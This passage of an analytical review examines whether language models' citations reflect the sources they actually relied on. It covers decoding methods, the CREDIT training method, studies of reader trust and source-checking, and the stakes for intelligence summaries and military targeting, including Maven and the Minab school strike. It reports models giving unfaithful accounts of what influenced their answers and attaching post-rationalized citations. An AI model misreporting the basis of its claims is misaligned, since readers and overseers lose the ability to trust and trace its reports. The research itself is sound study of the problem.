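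*p*(*y* with documents) × [*p*(*y* with documents) ÷ *p*(*y* without documents)]^α,

where α sets the strength of the adjustment and zero leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the documents date the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The model gives 1037 a probability of 0.6 with the documents and 0.9 without them, and it gives 1866 a probability of 0.4 with them and 0.05 without them. Ordinarily, 1037 is the more likely answer. With α = 1, the weight of 1037 becomes 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.4, and the weight of 1866 becomes 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 3.2. If these are the only two candidates, the model answers 1866 with a probability of 89%.

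Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain on measures of factual consistency in summaries by LLaMA, an early open model, and large improvements on tasks where the documents contradict what the model learned in training. The second result is evidence that the model's answers depend on the documents, because the answers change to match them. It does not show that the citations are accurate, since a model can take a fact from one passage and cite another. Relying more on the documents also makes the model more likely to repeat their errors.

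The method needn't add much computation when the documents are long. According to *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the second calculation processes the question and the answer so far but not the documents. With 1,000 tokens of documents and 100 tokens of question and answer, the total processed rises from 1,100 to 1,200. But like the detector Abbas and colleagues tested, the method needs access to the model's probabilities.

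### Training a model to report what changed its answer

A recent method called CREDIT uses causal dependence as both its training target and its test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) give a model a question with outside information that points to a particular answer, then ask the question four more times without that information. The information counts as influential if the model gives the indicated answer with it but at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gives a different answer with it, or gives the indicated answer at least three times without it. The researchers drop the cases in between.

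The model ends each answer with a line stating what it relied on. CREDIT corrects that line to match the measured influence, leaves the reasoning and answer unchanged, and trains the model on the result. The training covers suggestions from users, retrieved passages, results from software tools and answers from other AI systems.

Zhou and colleagues score a model by averaging two rates: the share of influential information it names and the share of non-influential information it correctly leaves out. Guessing gives 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven leading commercial and open models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 without such training. GPT-5.5 named the user's suggestion in 55% of cases where it had changed the answer, but also in 23% of cases where it had not. Teaching a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not help, because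 the acknowledgement didn't carry over to the final answer.

The 0.86 is limited evidence that the training works, because a program that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. This is mainly because models rarely give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. When the answer and the suggestion agree, the program always credits the suggestion, so it can't identify which suggestions were influential. CREDIT could still do so in those cases, which is better evidence that the training works. The trained model made mistakes in about 16% of the responses across several kinds of information. Training on users' suggestions alone made it worse at reporting the other kinds.

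Most of these tests used short questions and a single piece of information written to favour one answer. A long report built from dozens of overlapping documents is much harder to test, because removing any one document may not change the report. CREDIT also has a limitation common to all removal tests. If a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and also reads it in document 1, CREDIT teaches the model to write that it relied on nothing. The reader would then lose a useful reference, unless the developer kept ordinary citations to show support and used the extra line only to show dependence.

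## What readers do with citations

Automatic checks miss many of these problems, so readers have to find them by opening a source and comparing it with the answer. Most of what researchers know about how readers do this comes from studies of members of the public who had no deadline and nothing at stake. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how intelligence analysts use citations.

### Trust in cited answers

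In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 users of the survey platform Prolific asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some groups got citations from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

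Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, citations added 0.39 points, but when they were random the gain fell by 0.27, to about 0.13. The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that trust rose even with random citations. The one direct comparison between random citations and none covers only the citations that participants checked, and the difference was not significant. The regression also treats ten ratings from one person as ten independent observations, so the results look more certain than they are.

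The relevant citations came from a web search that ran after the chatbot had written its answer. They were all post-rationalized, and they made people trust the answers more.

Citations also seem to make people prefer an answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where users put a question to two anonymous search models and voted for the better answer. They analysed about 12,000 votes with a model of the form

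P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*s* + *βd*)),

where *s* is the difference in overall strength between the two systems, *d* is the scaled difference in their number of citations, and *β* is the weight of citations in the vote. They estimated *β* at 0.209. Between equally strong systems, one unit of *d* therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters apparently credited irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. But this is a correlation, and an answer with more citations may also come from a system that searched more thoroughly. The votes record which answer people liked and don't show what a trained person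 would act on.

The effect on trust may not last. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with source icons, a confidence level or neither. The icons and confidence levels slightly affected people's impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. That is reassuring for users who soon find out, but someone who condenses reports for a living may find out months later or never. Participants were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the display, so professionals doing high-stakes work may also start with less trust, though the experiment did not test such professionals.

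Some readers also take a citation to mean that the answer came from the cited source. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. One of them thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". These are only two people, but both assumed a causal link between source and answer that a post-rationalized citation lacks.

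### How often people open the sources

People say they check AI answers, but records of what people do look very different. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verified answers, and reviewing the sources was among the most common methods.

The largest record comes from Pew Research Center, which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that they made nearly 69,000 Google searches. Pew's researchers, quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, report that users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Many of these searches were probably trivial, such as looking up when a shop closes,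 and gave users little reason to check a source. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often people check citations when their job is to get a fact right.

People rarely click on references even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. The students rarely clicked on them and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The sample is too small to give precise rates.

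| Study | Task | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Everyday Google searches | Click on a link in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating trust in a chatbot's answers | Holding the mouse over a marker to see the address | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging accuracy | Click on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine |
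| Kim and colleagues, online | Answering hard factual questions | Click on a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Answering factual and mathematical questions | Click on a source | 63.8% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, and the 9.8% is a high estimate because most of those readers may never have opened the page. But the rates vary so much that the situation must matter a great deal. The highest comes from people who had to explain their reasoning as they worked, a condition closer to working in a supervised office than to searching at home. Individuals also differ: in the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 did so at every opportunity.

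None of these studies gave participants a deadline. The closest thing to evidence on time pressure is a remark by another of Warren and colleagues' interviewees, who said they would click on a source but probably not "in a rush", because of the extra work.

Professionals also appear to leave citations unchecked. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers surveyed said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people tried a system that helps write literature reviews, and 22 of them gave high ratings for their trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking. Those who expected it to save more time also tended to trust it more. These are answers to questionnaires, and intelligence analysts work under different rules. Training and personal responsibility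 should make analysts check more, but a heavy workload should make them check less, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Some evidence suggests that experts know how to check when they choose to. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 data analysts who verified analyses written by AI. Some went back to the original data when they could not tell how the system had reached an intermediate result. However, they were checking calculations, which have visible steps that a cited sentence lacks.

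### What opening a source corrects

The online experiment by Kim and colleagues is the best evidence on whether opening a source helps. In it, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question they saw a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Half the answers came with three links, and half came with an explanation.

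Without an explanation, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With an explanation, the reduction was smaller, from 82.8% to 76.9%. Most participants still agreed with the wrong answers in both cases. The links also made participants more confident in their final answers, including when the chatbot was wrong. In those cases, confidence without an explanation rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

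The next table shows how often participants ended up with the right answer.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants who opened a source did better in both columns. They chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because careful people click more. Still, 63% of those who opened a source for a wrong answer got the question wrong. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and they got the links by asking another system, Perplexity, why the given answer was correct. The pages were real and mostly accurate, but a given page may not have contained the fact needed to settle the question. An analyst who knows the subject might do much better.

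In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues had 162 members of the public check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from popular science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, a second saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The researchers excluded data from people who did not look at the supporting material. They told the third group that a different AI would check each answer, but they had the model that produced the answers write the explanations and instructed it to justify each answer.

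Each group's overall results determine the share of wrong details it accepted. If a group accepted a share *a* of all details and judged a share *c* correctly, it accepted (*a* − *c* + 0.3) ÷ 0.6 of the wrong ones.

| Supporting material | Time per detail | Accepted | Judged correctly | Wrong details accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 26% |
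| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 60% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, even though people who saw the model's explanation missed more than half of the errors. They accepted nearly everything and were usually right because most of the details were correct. People who saw the source's own words caught most of the errors.

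This matters under time pressure because the explanation was also the quickest to use. At these speeds, a reader would need about 55 minutes to check 100 claims against short passages and 76 minutes to check them against full articles, which were short and written for the general public. A reader with 20 minutes can check a sample or accept a machine's assurance for more of the claims. Irons and colleagues caution that professionals may be less inclined to accept such explanations. They set no time limit, so their results don't show how fast judgment would deteriorate under one.

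Finding a bad citation may not make people more careful with the next answer. Ding and colleagues found that participants' trust ratings did not fall significantly after they checked a random citation, although the researchers had expected a drop. Those participants may have seen only a web address, so the result is weak evidence about people who read the page.

### Sources that disagree and sources that agree

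All the errors in these experiments were factual errors or claims that the cited source did not support. A reader who opens the source may notice that it does not support the claim. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers thought aloud while working with AI tools, and one said of a reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." That researcher knew the field well enough to see the mismatch, and could then drop the claim or look for a better source.

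A reader who finds that a cited source supports the claim still can't tell whether the model used that source. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 10 don't support their claims. Of the 90 that do, the model used 75 and matched the other 15 to facts it already had in memory. A reader who checked all 100 without error would strike out the 10 but couldn't distinguish the 15 from the 75.

A post-rationalized citation is not necessarily bad for the reader, because a good source helps in deciding whether a claim is true even if the model never used it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote the answers and Perplexity supplied the links, so no linked page had shaped any answer. People who opened those pages still did better.

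Finding that the cited sources agree with an answer doesn't show that the system took the answer from them. A system that answers from memory and then looks for sources that agree would pass the same check, however many citations the reader opens. It could also have retrieved a document that contradicts the claim and not cited it, which a reader who opens only the cited documents won't discover. Yet someone who opens ten sources and finds that all ten agree will reasonably start to believe that the system takes its facts from its documents, and may check less from then on.

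## What the findings mean for intelligence summaries

Language models can draft intelligence summaries with citations. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes situation reports from news coverage. The system groups articles into events and has GPT-4 write questions about each event, such as whether Russia is positioning forces for a further advance. Smaller models find sentences that seem to answer each question, and GPT-4 summarizes the five best extracts with citations.

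In SmartBook's summaries, 97% of sentences had a citation. An entailment check measured citation precision at 64.7% and recall at 69.2%. Yet a senior analyst who edited 94 summaries to professional standards removed less than 2.5% of the content and spent most of the effort adding evidence. Perhaps most of the claims were true but cited the wrong article, or the entailment model was too strict.

Ten analysts with government or military experience also tried the system. They examined its sources closely at first, but less closely as they got used to it. Two said their trust depended on how much harm wrong information could do. Two decision-makers from Canadian government boards also cared about sources, but less than about getting information quickly and in the right format. These interviews support the concern that a run of good citations makes people check less, but they were about a prototype,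 so they don't show how often analysts check citations on duty.

Analysts also have to connect reports that don't mention each other. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do this with three sets of reports used to train analysts. The largest had 111 reports, 46 of them irrelevant. The models, which included GPT-4, mostly summarized what the reports stated and missed the implied connections. Current models are much stronger and may do better.

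In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force intelligence staff asks, as an open research question, how anyone could verify that model-written summaries trace back to their sources.

### What US sourcing rules require

The main US rule is Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists dates the directive to 22 January 2015. It covers designated types of finished analysis, not every message an analyst sends.

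Analysts must add a numbered endnote when the text names a source or when a specific part of the analysis "depends on a source". The endnote identifies the report, its producer, its date and its classification, and should point to the most original source that gives the information in usable form. A source descriptor explains how good the source is, for example whether it had direct access or may be biased. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole and where they corroborate or conflict with one another.

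The words "depends on" come close to the causal condition for a faithful citation. Material that only supplements the analysis belongs in a separate, optional list. But the directive is unclear about how to treat a report that supports a judgment without having shaped it. The optional list is for material that does not "affect or support" a specific part of the analysis, which seems to exclude such a report. The glossary's definition of sources also includes material "used to evaluate" the basis of an analysis, which could cover a report that an analyst found afterwards and used as a check.

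In a crisis, ODNI lets an agency send out a product first and reissue it with full sourcing within 30 days. The citations added later can still be faithful if the analyst kept notes on what the text was based on. They will be post-rationalized if a language model instead finds them by searching the archive for reports that match the finished text.

A supplementary standard of December 2024 deals with public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that it also covers how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative models. According to a summary by Pangea Research, a small firm, analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. An analyst could perhaps cite the model itself for a claim that no report supplied, much as Wallat and colleagues suggest naming "model memory" as a source. To do this, the analyst would first have to identify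 such claims.

### A test on geopolitical reports

The closest published test uses public reports of the kind analysts read. In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) collected 415 reports from 122 publishers, including think tanks, official bodies and humanitarian organizations. An open model, Gemma, wrote 5,525 questions about the reports and answered each one from eight retrieved passages, with citations. GPT-5.4 then graded the questions and answers. The researchers chose it by comparing its grades on 250 items with those of three human analysts.

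All 15 search systems placed a passage from the right report among their first ten results for at least 93% of the questions. Finding every passage that the reference answer cited was harder. BM25, the keyword formula, recovered 89% of those passages for factual questions and 78% for questions about risk.

Solopova and colleagues think keyword search did well because the questions and reports share distinctive names. Those names could also cause citation errors, since van Dort and Heuss's model cited documents largely because they contained a name from the question. In an archive where dozens of reports name the same commander, a model has many chances to cite the wrong report.

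The researchers also gave six open models the right passages and had GPT-5.4 grade their answers from 1 to 3. The table shows how often the best model, Llama-3.3-70B, did not get the top grade.

| Type of question | Flawed answers |
|---|---|
| Factual | 28% |
| Comparative | 38% |
| Inferential | 47% |
| Risk-oriented | 70% |

Many of these flaws were minor. Among the answers with the lowest grade, the most common fault was unsupported facts or figures, which affected 9% of answers. The 70% is also based on probably only about 11 questions, since the test used 250 items in roughly the same proportions as the full set, where 4.3% of questions concern risk. The three human analysts were the paper's authors or their colleagues, and their grades agreed only modestly beyond chance.

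The grades show whether the supplied passages supported an answer, but not whether the model used them. The search scores have a related weakness because the benchmark treats the passages Gemma cited as the correct ones. Solopova and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in how Gemma cites therefore carries over to the benchmark. If Gemma answered from memory and cited a passage that happened to agree, a search system would get credit for finding that passage.

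### From draft to verified product

Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, though 14 of them concern unrelated fields such as quantum computing and surgery. They counted 14 studies mainly about collecting information and 12 about analysing it, compared with six about verification, five about reporting and two about dissemination.

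A review that examined 48 studies in detail found only one that measured how often an open-source intelligence system made things up. That study reported a rate of 4%, with 96% of citations accurate and 89% of tasks completed. The system ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a private, curated collection, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Palmieri and colleagues point out that accurate citations don't show how the system selected and weighed its evidence.

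The review also describes a test that followed the work of security analysts, from sorting 488 articles to drafting a report. No model handled complex questions about attackers well enough for the analysts. In another study, ten professional threat hunters judged machine-written fake threat reports to be true about as often as real ones. A summary could therefore be wrong even if it cited such a report correctly and faithfully.

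Palmieri and colleagues conclude that models should help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. That division seems sensible given how little anyone has measured. But the lack of measurements doesn't show that current systems fail, and most of the reviewed studies date from 2023 to 2025.

### New reports and familiar facts

Conclusions about how models would cite classified reports are inferences from these public tests and the earlier experiments. Models cannot have memorized most new classified reports, so they should answer from memory less often than they do on Wikipedia questions. Qwen2.5-7B likewise answered from memory less often on facts it didn't already know. An agency that trains a model on its own archive would lose some of this advantage.

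The advantage also doesn't extend to familiar background, such as a general's career, the layout of a port, the range of a missile or the way an army usually positions its air defences. Suppose a report places an air-defence battery near a bridge without giving its purpose. The model might add that the battery is protecting the bridge, because that would fit doctrine, and cite the report for the whole sentence even though the report supports only the location. The model might also take a missile's range from memory and cite a report that gives the same figure. That citation supports the claim, but it is still post-rationalized because the model didn't get the figure from the report.

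Models may cite by matching words just as often with new reports, because doing so doesn't require memorization. For the same reason, the mistakes agents make when merging several documents will probably also occur with new reports.

Researchers could test part of this inference by running value substitution on older and newer reports in GeopoliticalQA and comparing the results. At least half of the reports date from 2025 or later, and Llama-3.3-70B was released in December 2024, so the model cannot have learned from those reports in training.

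### The case for accepting any correct citation

An analyst could reasonably reply that citations the system did not use when writing a summary do no harm as long as they are correct. If a commander wants to know whether a bridge is intact, a photograph showing that it is intact is equally good evidence whether the system saw it before writing the summary or found it afterwards.

Analysts also form hunches and then look for reports that support them, and they keep a good report even if the hunch came first. A system that cited only the reports it had used might leave out others that would help readers check its claims.

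This argument holds for the photograph, which settles the question on its own. It is less convincing when each report is only partial evidence and the reader doesn't know what else is in the archive, because how the system found a report then affects how much that report proves.

### One report out of 200

In a hypothetical case, a claim is as likely to be true as false. Before reaching a conclusion, an analyst reads one report, whose content is six times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds move from 1:1 to 6:1, which makes the claim 86% likely.

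Now suppose a system has already written the claim and searches 200 reports for any one that fits. Each report has a 3% chance of fitting if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.97^200 = 99.8% if the claim is true, and

1 − 0.99^200 = 86.6% if it is false.

Finding a report that fits is therefore only 1.15 times likelier if the claim is true, which raises the claim's probability from 50% to about 54%. The increase is small because a search of 200 reports will usually find something that fits even if the claim is false. Each report here is weaker evidence than the analyst's, but that makes little difference. If the 3% were 6%, each report would be six times likelier to fit if the claim were true, as the analyst's was, and the claim's probability would still rise only to about 54%.

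The calculation assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one report fits doesn't change the chance that another does. But real reports often copy one another. If the 200 reports consisted of ten copies each of 20 originals, the search would have only 20 independent chances to succeed, and finding a fit would raise the probability to about 71%.

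Reading the whole set gives a different result, because the reader learns how many reports fit. With *k* fitting reports out of 200 independent ones, the odds in favour of the claim are

3^*k* × (0.97 ÷ 0.99)^(200 − *k*).

| Reports that fit | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 6 | 93% |

On average, six reports would fit a true claim and two would fit a false one, so finding only one is strong evidence against the claim. Yet the system could attach the same correct citation to a claim with a 5% chance of being true and to one with a 93% chance. The example also leaves out reports that contradict the claim, which would lower its probability further.

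A faithful citation doesn't guarantee fair selection either, because a model can take its answer from one passage and ignore another that contradicts it. But a system that searches with the original question can at least find reports on both sides, whereas one that searches with its finished answer is looking for reports that support it.

US rules only partly address selection. In *ICD 203*, its directive on analytic standards, ODNI tells analysts to use all relevant information available. The summary statement in Directive 206 is a natural place to mention conflicting reports, but the statement is optional. ODNI also forbids analysts to list extra references solely to show how widely they searched. This keeps reference lists short, but it means readers can't tell from the endnotes whether the analyst consulted one report or 200. Stating how many reports the system searched, how many supported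 the claim and how many conflicted with it would help more than another citation.

### Repeated reports and hidden origins

Several correct citations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Three independent reports, each six times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, would raise the claim's probability from 50% to 99.5% (odds of 216:1). If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability reaches only 86%.

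A search for text that resembles the claim is likely to return all three reports, because copies resemble one another. In GeopoliticalQA, about 2.8% of the passages were exact duplicates, and Solopova and colleagues did not check for reissued or jointly published reports. They gave a search system full credit for finding an identical copy of the right passage. That is fair in a test of search, but an analyst following Directive 206 should cite the most original source. The supplementary standard, as Pangea Research describes it, also requires the citation to say when a data provider is not the original source. Repetition is a problem even when citations are faithful, because a model can draw on all three reports and still wrongly treat them as independent confirmation.

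A citation can also hide the real basis of a claim. Suppose an agency withdraws a report because its informant lied, and analysts look for every summary that cites it. They will miss any summary that contains a claim drawn from the withdrawn report but cites another report that agreed. They may also waste time on claims that cite the withdrawn report but never depended on it. The source descriptor describes the cited report, so it will be misleading if the claim came from a web page in the model's training data.

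ODNI also wants agencies to be able to use sourcing information to assess the "use and utility" of their sources. Post-rationalized citations would credit reports that contributed nothing to the summary. An agency that relied on citation counts could keep paying for the wrong sources.

Whether an unused citation matters therefore depends on what the reader needs it for. A reader judging one claim needs good evidence and a fair account of the other reports, but doesn't need to know where the sentence came from. An agency needs that information if it has to trace the effects of a bad report or decide which sources are worth keeping.

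### Readers who cannot open the source

Many readers of an intelligence summary aren't cleared to open an intercept it cites. ODNI lets analysts leave details out of an endnote so that it isn't classified higher than the main text, as long as someone with the right access can still find the source. Agencies can alter or remove the sourcing in less classified copies, and they must remove it before public release. Some readers receive only a tearline, a version for wider distribution. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tearlines to be classified at the lowest level that still protects sensitive sources and methods.

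For these readers, a citation that doesn't support its claim is as hard to detect as one the model never used. They also can't tell whether three cited intercepts record the same conversation, so they can only decide how far to trust the citations as a whole.

The citation then helps only if someone with clearance has checked it. A reviewer could compare each claim with the intercept before release and record the result in the summary. That would restore the check on whether the intercept supports the claim, but it wouldn't show whether the model used the intercept to produce the claim. A paraphrase of the intercept by the same model would be a poor substitute, since in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who relied on a model's explanation missed more than half of the errors.

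Restricted sources also create a risk of disclosure, even when the claim is true. Suppose a system reads in a secret intercept that a ship will sail on Tuesday. It also finds two newspaper articles, one giving Tuesday and the other Wednesday. It states confidently that the ship will sail on Tuesday and cites only the first article. The citation is correct, but a reviewer who sees only a newspaper reference may clear the sentence for wide release. Readers who notice the confident choice of Tuesday could then infer that the agency knows more than the newspapers.

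A fairly simple remedy in this invented case is for the system to log every report in the model's input and for the reviewer to classify the sentence at the level of the most sensitive one. Some sentences would be classified higher than necessary, but the protection would not depend on the model citing what it used.

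## What the findings mean for target nominations

The sources in a target nomination have to establish what a place is, where it is and why a commander should approve striking it.

### From database to approval

US military staff keep this material in a target folder, a file about one target. A folder typically holds the target's identity and coordinates, images, a description of what it does for the enemy, the intelligence behind that description and an assessment of the danger to civilians. Before approval, intelligence staff check the evidence (vetting), and planners and lawyers check whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law (validation).

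Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the wider targeting process, based on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for units.

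A false entry in the database can pass through all of these steps. If the database wrongly lists a building as a command post, a lawyer assessing the strike may reason correctly and still reach the wrong answer.

### What language models do in Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Much of Maven's AI does not process language. For example, computer-vision models find objects in images, and a separate algorithm ranks the weapons available for a strike.

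Drawing on unpublished Palantir documents, CSIS also describes three language-model tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organization's information, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions that call a language model. Threads sounds closest to the retrieval systems in the experiments. But CSIS does not mention citations in the output of any of these tools, and no public account appears to show that Maven attaches citations to its recommendations.

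According to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. This is the nearest thing on record to a disclosure of sources, but such a label tells readers that AI helped make the product, not which source a claim came from.

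Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language tools, but accounts of what it does there differ. Defense One, again following Joshi, says Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps coordinate Maven's other parts. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the geospatial agency, who said language models can find patterns in thousands of image detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Both accounts may be right, since a model that only interprets evidence can still influence a nomination that someone else writes.

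Central Command has confirmed that it uses AI tools in the war with Iran, but it had not named Maven when Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson spoke to Hendrix for *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). Manson said she had identified the system as Maven with Claude through her own reporting. The model may have changed since then. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and CSIS could not establish which model would replace it in Maven.

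### The pace of targeting

Published figures on the pace of strikes count different things. The US military said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the Trump administration gave a total of 11,000 by the war's 32nd day, an average of about 340 a day.

Claims about the software's capacity are much higher. Newswav reports Whitworth's figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain from language models, but its source is an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book, so it may not be independent confirmation.

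In the Democracy Now! broadcast, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, they spent about five minutes on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product and may have exaggerated, but his claim shows that Palantir considers it an achievement to spend so little human time on each target.

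None of these figures measures accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that no evidence shows Maven has made targeting more accurate. Its main example is a 2019 strike in Syria that involved no language model. Maven's computer vision had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the strike on it killed two men. A survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected this account.

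### The operator who clicked "accept"

GZERO Media also retells Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the software had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and GZERO does not say that a language model produced the suggestions, which may well have come from computer vision.

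Citations would have given him something to check. But the studies of public trust in cited answers suggest that if he had come to trust the system, citations might also have made the next click easier.

Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Palantir's reported statement on the school strike described below is about who is responsible for data, not who makes the decision.

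A human decision is a safeguard only if the person can find out what the recommendation is based on. Witnesses at a congressional hearing made a similar point, saying that human approval may not be enough when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

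The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a fence between the two by 2016. A Reuters report in TimesLIVE, *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), found that the school had a website and a local business listing, and that its brightly painted walls were visible from space as early as 2018.

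Several accounts agree that an outdated database entry played a part. According to a New York Times report summarized by Human Rights Watch (2026), the military's preliminary inquiry found that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officials involved in the later internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff had fed the site into Maven without correcting its classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. It is unclear from this account whether software or staff made the recommendation.

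The military had at least two warnings. CNN reported that the military's targeting platform flagged records that nobody had updated for years, and that commanders set these alerts aside to move quickly. According to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the CNN report, a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before staff could add it to the target list. The other warning was specific to the school. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database, so the information never reached the commanders.

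The officials also said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. An anonymous source said the company had since added a feature that looks for such problems.

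No published account appears to establish that a language model had any part in selecting or describing the school site. Staff used Maven, which contained a language model, but that does not show what the model did with this target.

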